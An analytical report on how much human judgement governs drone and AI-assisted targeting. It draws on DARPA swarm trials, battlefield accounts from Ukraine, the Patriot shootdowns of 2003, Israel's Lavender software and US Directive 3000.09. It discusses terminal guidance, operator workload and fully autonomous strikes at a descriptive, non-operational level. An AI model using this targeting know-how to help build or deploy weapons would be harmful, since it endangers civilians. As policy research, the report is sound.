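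The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the Pentagon's claim that the project has built capabilities that cut operator workload, but gives no number of vehicles and no measurements. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered their effect on workload. Control by one operator remains a goal rather than a finding until the Pentagon publishes the results, which it has promised to do when the competition ends.

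A much smaller test earlier in the year, the Pentagon's first Swarm Forge experiment on 8 January 2026, included a mock attack. One drone led three expendable ones, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. Breaking Defense received two accounts of who chose the targets. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, said a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software.

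The two accounts might be compatible if the leading drone only had to find tanks that the operator had already chosen. If it picked them itself, the group was acting as an autonomous weapon. Film of the strike would look the same either way. A ratio of four drones to one operator also means little unless it is clear what the operator decided.

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested a team against an enemy controlled by other people, though only in simulation. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of smaller air-launched systems. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This is encouraging for teams, but it isn't evidence about a single operator because 13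 people shared the work. The ratings could also have stayed stable because the soldiers checked each thing less carefully as they got busier.

| Trial | Robots | People | Communications | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon-led team, 2021 | Up to 93 physical ones for a lone commander, plus simulated ones | One commander and a support team | Repeated accidental failures | Workload |
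| Northrop Grumman, 2021 | 174 physical ones | One operator and 12 or 13 others | Occasional faults | Objects found and area covered |
| Swarm Forge, January 2026 | 4 drones | One operator, according to Auterion | No disruption reported | Three simulated tanks hit |
| Army Research Laboratory, 2026 | Two ground robots plus aircraft, all simulated | 13 soldiers | "Contested conditions" | Coordination and workload ratings |
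| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, 2026 | No figure yet | One operator is the goal | Must cope with broken links | No results yet |

### From searching to approving attacks

The robots at Fort Campbell could easily tell enemies from civilians because printed tags identified them. From a distance, a robot could read only whether a tag stood for a person or an object. Closer up, it could read a second code inside the first, which showed whether the person or object was hostile, harmless or friendly. Only 26 of the town's 1,901 tags were dynamic. The "civilians" could not pick up anything that looked like a rifle, nor could the "fighters" pass for civilians.

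DARPA used tags so that the teams could concentrate on handling large numbers of robots. That was reasonable for a research programme, but it meant the trials barely tested misidentification, which CNA linked to many civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Adams and colleagues accept that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors or have to show its level of confidence, and that either could increase the commander's workload, but they do not estimate by how much.

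The commanders also had no useful video. The Raytheon-led team had tried live video in earlier experiments and found it of little use outdoors, because the picture quality was poor, the network could carry few feeds and robots kept losing contact. Indoors there was no connection at all. The commander therefore saw an icon labeled "hostile" but could not see what it represented. That is enough to send another robot to look, but an operator who approved a strike on this basis would be in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, who had a machine's assessment and no picture to check it against.

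Adding video would use up the time that the software saved. Northrop Grumman's 100 robots found about 600 objects in 20 minutes, or 30 a minute. If only one object in ten needed a human decision, and each decision took the 20 seconds allowed in the earlier examples, the operator would have no time left to command the robots.

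## What combat records show

Combat is a better test than any trial of whether operators and machines pick out the right targets, because people and vehicles on a battlefield carry no printed tags. But outsiders have less evidence from combat than from trials. Armies seldom publish what their weapons hit by mistake, and most information about semi-autonomous drones comes from the people who build, buy or use them.

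### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both use small drones like the one in the opening example, which keep pursuing a marked target after the link drops. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the operator of such a Russian drone still has to determine the target.

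Some longer-range drones rely more on software. According to the Defence Ministry account that Euromaidan Press relayed, operators send some Ukrainian drones to a grid square to find a target there. These drones can strike up to 200 km behind the front, and their software also steers the final dive. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes a similar division of work. He thinks armies will still need the operator for some time, because a drone that flew 200 km alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

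People describe both arrangements as AI guiding the last part of the flight, although the operator designates a vehicle in the first and only an area in the second.

A pilot who makes the final choice may still depend on software to detect the target. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 report for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quotes an enthusiastic description of such software, in which you may not even see the target while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and has already put a square on it. A pilot who attacks what is in the square without making out the vehicle himself has approved a target that the software identified. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

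It is hard to tell how many drones have these functions. CSIS found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In May 2026 a New York Times profile of the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, still described Ukraine's use of AI in weapons as embryonic, according to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian version, *Настъпват роботите-убийци*. But one of UNN's experts says AI target recognition is visible in practically every video that Ukrainian drone units release of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. Both accounts could be right, because long-range drones are a small part of the total and units choose which strikes to show.

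### Who says that it hits more often

CSIS collected the best-known figures from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Other claims are easy to mistake for hit rates but measure different things. One appears in a photo caption in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to Ukraine's official fundraising platform. Another comes from the founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, who spoke to Euromaidan Press.

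| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 70–80% success with autonomous navigation, 10–20% without | Officials and manufacturers, to CSIS | Whether the drone arrives within a reasonable radius of the target |
| Success rates as high as 95% with AI assistance | A caption in UNITED24 Media that gives no source | Interceptor drones bringing down aircraft and other drones |
| Over 80% certainty in identifying Russian targets | The founder of Lancelot Systems, to Euromaidan Press | The software's confidence in its own label |
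| AI-assisted drones regularly miss targets that pilots can see | An unnamed officer of Ukraine's drone forces, to Euromaidan Press | Detection in battlefield tests |

None of these comes from an independent observer who counted strikes. The officer's complaint deserves some weight because he had no product to sell and was criticising his own side's models. But it doesn't contradict the CSIS figures, because software can be poor at finding a tank in a field and still be very good at steering to one a pilot has already found.

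Terminal guidance very probably raises the hit rate, because the drone can continue its attack after losing its link to the operator. The size of the gain is much less certain, since it depends on how much jamming the crews faced. Comparing hit rates would also be misleading if crews saved the drones with terminal guidance for targets they expected to hit. A fair test would randomly assign drones with and without terminal guidance to similar crews attacking similar targets.

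### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked airfields far from the front with quadcopters launched from inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators manually selected the final "target groups" on their screens. Each drone could adjust its course if it lost the radio signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and detonate by itself on impact.

If an operator marked a single bomber and the link was then lost, the drone only had to reach it, but if the operator had marked a row of bombers, the drone also had to select one. Both cases are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, because a particular row of parked aircraft is a specific target group. Without a count of the drones that lost their links, nobody can say how often the software had to complete the attack.

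The operation provides no evidence about one person commanding many robots, although it is sometimes cited as a glimpse of mass drone warfare. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, which is roughly one pilot per drone, the same ratio as flying them by hand.

The targets also made control unusually easy. Bombers on a military airfield look like nothing a civilian owns, and they stay in place. A target designation is therefore still valid ten minutes later, unless an aircraft takes off or people gather beside it. Controlling the same drones would be much harder on a road, where the trucks are moving and some carry civilian goods.

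### Groups of drones in combat

Combat reports describe much smaller groups of coordinated drones than those in DARPA's field trials. The most detailed public account is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on Ukrainian units using software from Swarmer, a local company. One unit had used the software more than 100 times. A typical mission involved three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs. The largest group used in combat had eight drones, though the company had tested more than 25 together.

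The crew had three people, a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, the same mission would have needed nine. The reduction helps an army short of soldiers, but three people for three drones is still one person per drone. With eight drones, the ratio rises to 2.7 drones per person, compared with 12 or 13 for Northrop Grumman's team at Fort Campbell.

Soldiers gave the group a target area, and the drones coordinated when each would drop its bombs. The company said that a person still decided whether to attack. That decision therefore seems to have been a group approval, covering the attack on a position as a whole rather than each bomb. Group approval may leave little room for machine error when two bombers attack one trench, but it would cover many more choices that no person had reviewed if 25 drones were spread over several kilometres.

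These missions go beyond the small experiments that CSIS found a few months earlier, but a three-drone group rarely produces a dozen requests in a minute.

### Libya and the Kargu-2

Several reports claim that a weapon chose its own victims. The first to attract worldwide attention was published in 2021 by a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council. According to the panel, Libyan government forces pursued supply convoys and retreating fighters of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, using drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that these autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

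A semi-autonomous drone can also attack without a link, so this ability alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that its experts meant a weapon that also looks for targets itself. But the phrase describes what the weapon could do, and the panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 without an operator choosing the target.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, disputes that the weapon acted autonomously. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out the whole of a precision strike. A manufacturer's statement about intended use is weak evidence of what soldiers did in Libya. Still, those who claim the weapon acted autonomously have to supply the evidence. Their evidence indicates that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not who or what selected a particular target.

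### Russia's V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for Russia. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Just Security writes that it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Stepanenko was more sceptical in her interview with Euromaidan Press, saying of the war in general that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". Two developers with Ukraine's National Guard spoke to the same outlet under call signs. One thought both sides already had the capability but rarely used it, and the other thought nobody had made such systems reliable.

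The July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is the strongest case so far. The Ukrainian investigators' evidence that software chose the exact target there (probably propane tanks), first reported by the New York Times, has three parts:

- The drones had no antennas for remote control.
- They carried small commercial computers, and the American manufacturer confirmed from photographs that they were its product.
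- An unencrypted computer held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object that the system would recognise and attack.

The missing antennas prove little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can fly a programmed route to a fixed point without any link. The computer proves that the drone could process images. The code is the most important evidence, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need to recognise propane tanks.

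Reports differ on how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the computers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones, and Rzeczpospolita reports that the American journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports that experts found the computer in this drone as well. If the investigators reasoned from similar drones, their conclusion is plausible but rests on less direct evidence. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, called the attack the first documented case of its kind, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. The investigators also work for Ukraine, which is at war with the country they accuse.

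Even if they are right, the deaths do not fit the usual picture of a machine that mistakes civilians for soldiers. The drone failed to get round a building next to the petrol station, hit its wall and exploded. No person or program had picked out the three people who died, among them a 19-year-old student, but a person had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. If an operator had approved the propane tanks as a target on a screen, there would have been a human in the loop, but no one at the station would have been safer.

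### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The most explicit claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. He said Ukrainian soldiers sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions, instructed to attack whatever they found. UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and one truck had been hit.

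If this happened as he described it, it was a fully autonomous attack under any definition, because people chose only the area and the drones selected every target within it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls it a one-off test that killed two Russian soldiers.

Only Kokhanovskyy's word supports the claim. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence to date that such a weapon has killed soldiers, and according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the government in Kyiv has not confirmed the test. He also has an interest in the subject, because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. But his account is somewhat more credible because he admitted to a test that may have broken his country's rules, and because it includes a plausible detail, a later inspection by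 ordinary drones.

The account also doesn't say what happened to most of the ten drones. The two soldiers and the truck account for at most three, unless several drones hit the same target. The others may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the later flights missed. There was no video feed on which anyone could have noticed a wounded man or someone trying to surrender. The drones would count as a coordinated group in the sense used here only if they shared information with each other, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that they did.

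Fedorov made a similar claim with more authority. According to Цензор.НЕТ, he told The Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea over several months, and that it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment without killing any civilians. He was in a position to know, having been defence minister until his dismissal, which Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* and other outlets reported in July 2026. He is also the most prominent Ukrainian advocate of such weapons, and had told the New York Times in May that only autonomous weapons could guarantee the world's security.

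### Whether Ukraine forbids AI in the final stage

Ukraine's Defence Ministry has publicly described drones whose software recognises the target and steers the final dive, and it presented them as a success. Small Wars Journal wrote in August 2026 that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception, but that cannot be right as it stands, because such a ban would outlaw the ministry's own drones.

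A narrower version of the rule is more believable. In June the same journal wrote that Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous *targeting* at the final stage, and UNITED24 Media describes the rule as a ban on fully autonomous operation, with a human verifying targets in the final stages of interception. Under this version, AI may track the target and steer to it as long as a person has checked what it is. The rule may have begun with drones that shoot down other drones, the kind Kokhanovskyy is building, and writers may then have applied it to ground attacks. That is a guess based on the word "interception", but it would explain the odd wording.

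The narrower rule fits what Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă for its October 2026 report *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, which is that the decision to attack remains with people. It fits the ministry's own account less well. The ministry describes software that marks a target once it recognises one and then dives, and doesn't mention a person confirming the mark. The ministry may have left out a step it took for granted, or it may regard sending the drone to the grid square as the human decision.

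Fedorov's description of the tests in Crimea is harder to reconcile with any ban. Either the ban exempts tests or the ministry can set it aside. UNITED24 Media reports in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and CSIS found earlier that neither Ukraine's laws nor its policies define them. Without a fixed definition of "fully autonomous", the ministry has a lot of freedom to decide which drones the ban covers.

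Ukraine permits AI in the final stage of an attack, and its declared practice is that a person decides on the target. Official statements do not establish that a person must look at each vehicle after the software has found it. It is clearer that policy is moving toward more autonomy. When the government let companies train their software on combat footage in March 2026, Fedorov described its task as making drones more autonomous so that they could find targets faster and help make decisions, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*.

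### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A rule that a person must verify each target protects people only if the person actually does so. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The American Patriot air-defence system is an older and much better documented test of this view.

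During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misclassified them as enemy missiles. In March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. In April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot computer had identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had also not yet arrived, so its crew lacked the wider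 picture of the airspace that other units had.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A person was in the loop and approved the attack. But the crew's information came almost entirely from the system that had made the mistake, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

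The F/A-18 case shows how a person can lose even the power to approve. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts it in *Army of None* (2018). When a missile appeared on the display, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. She meant to wait before firing and believed she could still decide, but the system had earlier been set to automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

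In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating rules were largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed the system for, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft. With around 60 Patriot units watching about 41,000 coalition sorties, even a very rare error was likely at some point.

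Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about one in 20,000. They also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The rates differ so much because real targets were rare, as in the earlier example of one rocket launcher among 50 lorries.

The record supports Hoskins only in part. The operators deferred to the machine, and their presence did not save anyone. But the inquiries traced this to specific causes: broad criteria, missing information, and training that taught deference. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which makes sense only if a person with better information and different training could have stopped the attack. In the Tornado case, waiting a little longer would probably have prevented it.

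### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza had spent less time than that on people who posed no immediate threat to them. Six officers told him about Lavender, software that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

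One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the roles concerned. This check could catch women marked by mistake, but not men. The officers also said that the army approved wide use of the software after reviewing a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90% of the time. An error rate of 10% across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

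Earlier examples in this report also allowed twenty seconds for checking a vehicle on a screen. An operator with a clear picture might well tell a tank from a bus in that time, but it is too short to establish whether a named person belongs to an armed group, because the evidence is in records that take far longer to read.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides may be describing the same software, since a database that ranks people by their links to others can be called a tool or a source of recommendations, but they clearly disagree about how it was used. The officers were anonymous,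 and outsiders cannot inspect the logs that would show how long each approval took. Their account still carries more weight than a rumour because six people with direct experience gave it, and a rule requiring independent checks does not prove that analysts made them.

Lavender concerned lists of people to attack, not the steering of weapons. People planned and carried out the strikes, often with crewed aircraft, so this is not a case of armed robots. It is relevant because the approval comes at the same point as an operator's designation of a target, and a weapon with perfect terminal guidance would have carried out a wrong approval as precisely as a correct one. The officers also described designations that went out of date under human control, when bombs hit homes after the marked man had left because nobody had checked again.

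### Missing records

Much of the public evidence on drones consists of videos that military units choose to release. These videos show that a drone can hit a truck, but not how often drones miss. A unit that publishes 50 successful strikes may have flown 60 missions or 600.

Terminal guidance widens the gap in the records. The video stops when the link fails, so the strikes in which the machine did the most by itself leave the least footage. Someone learns the result only if another drone is watching or a later flight finds the wreck. Small Wars Journal's August article also says that autonomous weapons may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes violations easier to deny. A tracking failure that sent a drone into a civilian truck would probably go unrecorded unless the victims' side reported it.

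Much of the rest is secret. Armies have good reasons not to reveal how their weapons recognise targets, and the same reasons apply to error figures. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Defence Ministry has a separate set of test images, including tanks under camouflage and in bushes, for measuring how often recognition software raises false alarms. Outsiders would learn more about misidentification from the test results than from any number of strike videos, although the results would come from images and not from combat.

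Nearly everyone who speaks about these weapons has something to gain. Manufacturers want contracts, Kokhanovskyy wants looser rules, and Ukrainian investigators want the world to take Russian drones seriously. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in an interview that "humanity is losing control", and TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* (2026) rightly notes that he is hardly neutral. These interests don't make the claims false, but where outsiders could count, their figures were lower than the official ones. Ukraine said that Spiderweb had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. Outsiders can use satellite photographs to check claims about bombers on an airfield, but not claims about a lorry that burned on a road behind the front.

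Data on civilian harm are the scarcest of all. Fedorov said that the tests in Crimea killed no civilians, but he did not say how many strikes there were or how anyone checked them on territory that Russia holds. A record of no civilian deaths means little if there were few strikes. Even if each strike had a 1 in 20 chance of killing a civilian, there would be a 36% chance of no civilian deaths in 20 strikes and an 8% chance of none in 50.

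## What US policy and the UN talks require of human control

Outsiders can rarely tell from wreckage or a video how much a person decided, so the rules an army must follow before it attacks matter a lot. For American weapons, many of those rules are in Directive 3000.09. The laws of war apply to every army, and governments have been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons need their own rules.

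### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The directive's central rule is that both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must be designed to let the people who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because this rule is about design, it requires only that a person be able to exercise that judgement. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

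The Pentagon has deliberately never fixed what "appropriate" means. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. Human judgement here means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it doesn't require manual control. A commander who chooses the area and time of an attack is exercising judgement, even if he never sees a target.

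The current policy also requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its users intended. In its 2012 policy, the Pentagon promised to "ensure" such performance. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 policy, calls the new wording a softer requirement in his commentary, *NOTEWORTHY*. He also points out that the limit on area is new, and takes it to mean that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

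The operator's display must make clear which actions he has to perform and which the system will perform, and it must report the system's status. He must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which matters most for swarms.

None of these requirements is numerical. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person may command, no minimum time for a decision and no maximum age for a designation. It gives one of the department's under secretaries the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't state them. An operator who gets 12 approval requests in a minute may well be unable to exercise appropriate judgement, but because no set limit has been exceeded, someone would have to make that case.

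### Which weapons need senior approval

Some weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second.

| Weapon | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
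| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal and non-physical force (such as jamming) against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that also has a semi-autonomous mode | Yes |

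A semi-autonomous weapon still needs testing, a legal review and trained operators. But the military service that buys it is responsible for most of that, and no senior official outside the service has to ask whether operators have enough time to judge each target. Officials must at least document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre says the old rules did not require this, so a weapon could move through the acquisition process without anyone considering whether it needed that review.

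Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. This rule covers the drones that a change of settings could make autonomous. The rule depends on someone noticing the change and considering it significant, which is easier with new hardware than with a software update.

The exemption for supervised weapons expanded in 2023. Under the old text, the people supervising such a weapon had to be where the weapon was, so that, as Scharre notes, they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. They can now supervise it over a network, so stopping it may depend on the connection working. The exempt defensive weapons select their own targets and a person can only stop them, so Human Rights Watch is mistaken in describing them as semi-autonomous.

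The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, including weapons that select people as targets. Those weapons need senior review, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. In 2012 the Department of Defense stated that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every weapon. The Congressional Research Service reports that a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

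### When the link fails

The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon did not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. If the soldier's drone lost contact, it could finish its attack on the marked truck but could not choose and attack another one on its own.

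That sentence is missing from the 2023 text. Other provisions cover some of the same ground:

- A weapon that its users intend to pick new targets once the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption from senior review.
- Any weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area must break off or get more input from an operator. Without a link, only breaking off is possible.
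- The glossary counts degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

Removing the sentence changed less in practice than it appears to, because the old rule allowed exceptions. Meeting it was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, and the next paragraph of the 2012 text let senior officials approve weapons that didn't meet those conditions. Under either version, a drone that searches for a new target after losing its communications link needs their approval.

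Still, the 2012 rule was better in one respect, because it told engineers directly what a drone must not do when nobody can reach it. Under the 2023 policy, they have to work this out from a definition that depends on what the weapon's users intend. If a drone's tracker slips from the marked truck to a similar one after the link fails, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. A reviewer applying the 2012 rule could have asked whether the manufacturer had designed the drone to prevent it. A reviewer today can still object under the general rules on testing and failure, but no rule addresses this exact case.

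### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it. He calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop. His office rewrote the text, and he says it left that phrase out intentionally.

One of his examples is Phalanx, a gun that has defended American ships since 1980. The crew normally controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft approach than people can handle, an operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The operator exercises judgement in deciding to make that switch. Another is a future missile that uses image-recognition software to look for its target after launch, when nobody can overrule it. Horowitz argues that the commander who authorised the attack and the operator who launched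 the missile have both exercised judgement, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

Horowitz's harder case is a group of uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers they identify. No person selects the individual bombers, so the aircraft are autonomous weapons under the directive's definitions, but Horowitz still finds human judgement in the decision to send them. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because it would meet a much wider variety of targets and situations.

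Human Rights Watch doesn't dispute his reading of the text, but it complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also objects to the secrecy of the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, and in January 2023 an official would not tell campaigners whether any had done so since.

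Human Rights Watch also regrets that the Pentagon deleted several references to "control". It argues that the word covers both the mental judgement and the physical act of preventing harm. An official said the Pentagon deleted the references for technical accuracy, because people had asked how control differed from judgement. In the passage that Human Rights Watch cites, the old wording concerned losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, so deleting it did not in itself lower the standard for operators.

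The full text of the new definition of an "unintended engagement" includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". This weakens another of Human Rights Watch's criticisms, which is its fear that the definition covers only force directed at the wrong target and leaves out unintended harm to civilians nearby.

The main disagreement is whether a decision before launch is enough. Horowitz says the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. This is a good argument against requiring that a person be able to intervene until impact, since nobody can recall a shell. It is less convincing on who decides what is appropriate. Horowitz relies on the commander's accountability, which works only if someone can later establish what the commander knew and intended. The combat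 records suggest that this will often be impossible.

The US government has written a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that its 2022 nuclear policy commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using them.

### The new targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon didn't publish it, so outsiders know it only from the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

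A new chapter on the future of targeting expects a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them. It goes further, saying that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This prediction doesn't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

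Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use, and the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". That warning may not be enough, since most people in Holbrook's drone task deferred to the robot despite a similar warning.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, but if Horowitz is right about the directive, the Pentagon could change that practice without breaking its own rules.

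The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed at the beginning of September, and a search of news coverage since August found no new directive. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and explain why.

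The memorandum gives little indication of what a new directive would require of operators. Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI, and it attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. The sentence ordering the update mentions the chain of command and the changing capabilities of AI, but not human judgement or the selection of targets. The Pentagon could therefore keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or replace it.

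The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. A strict reading would therefore rule out AI guidance in any weapon that finishes its attack out of contact, which an administration in a hurry to adopt AI can't have intended. The Pentagon will more likely read "controllable" as requiring that someone can correct the system between missions, or that it breaks off by itself under set conditions. The memorandum doesn't specify which of these standards applies, though they differ greatly for the people near a target.

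### What the laws of war require between designation and impact

The laws of war apply to attacks with any weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions to protect them.

Distinction means the soldier may attack the truck only if it is a military objective, for example because it is carrying ammunition to the front rather than furniture. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Precautions include verifying the target and choosing weapons and methods that reduce the danger to civilians.

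Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but a 2005 Red Cross study of customary law concluded that every party to a conflict must do everything feasible to meet this duty.

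In the 60-second strike described earlier, the soldier has a working link for the first 20 seconds. If he sees a family walk up to the truck in time to react, and the harm to them would be excessive, he must abort. Once the link fails, he can no longer see what is happening or stop the strike. Losing the link does not by itself make the attack unlawful, just as firing an artillery shell is not unlawful merely because no one can call it back.

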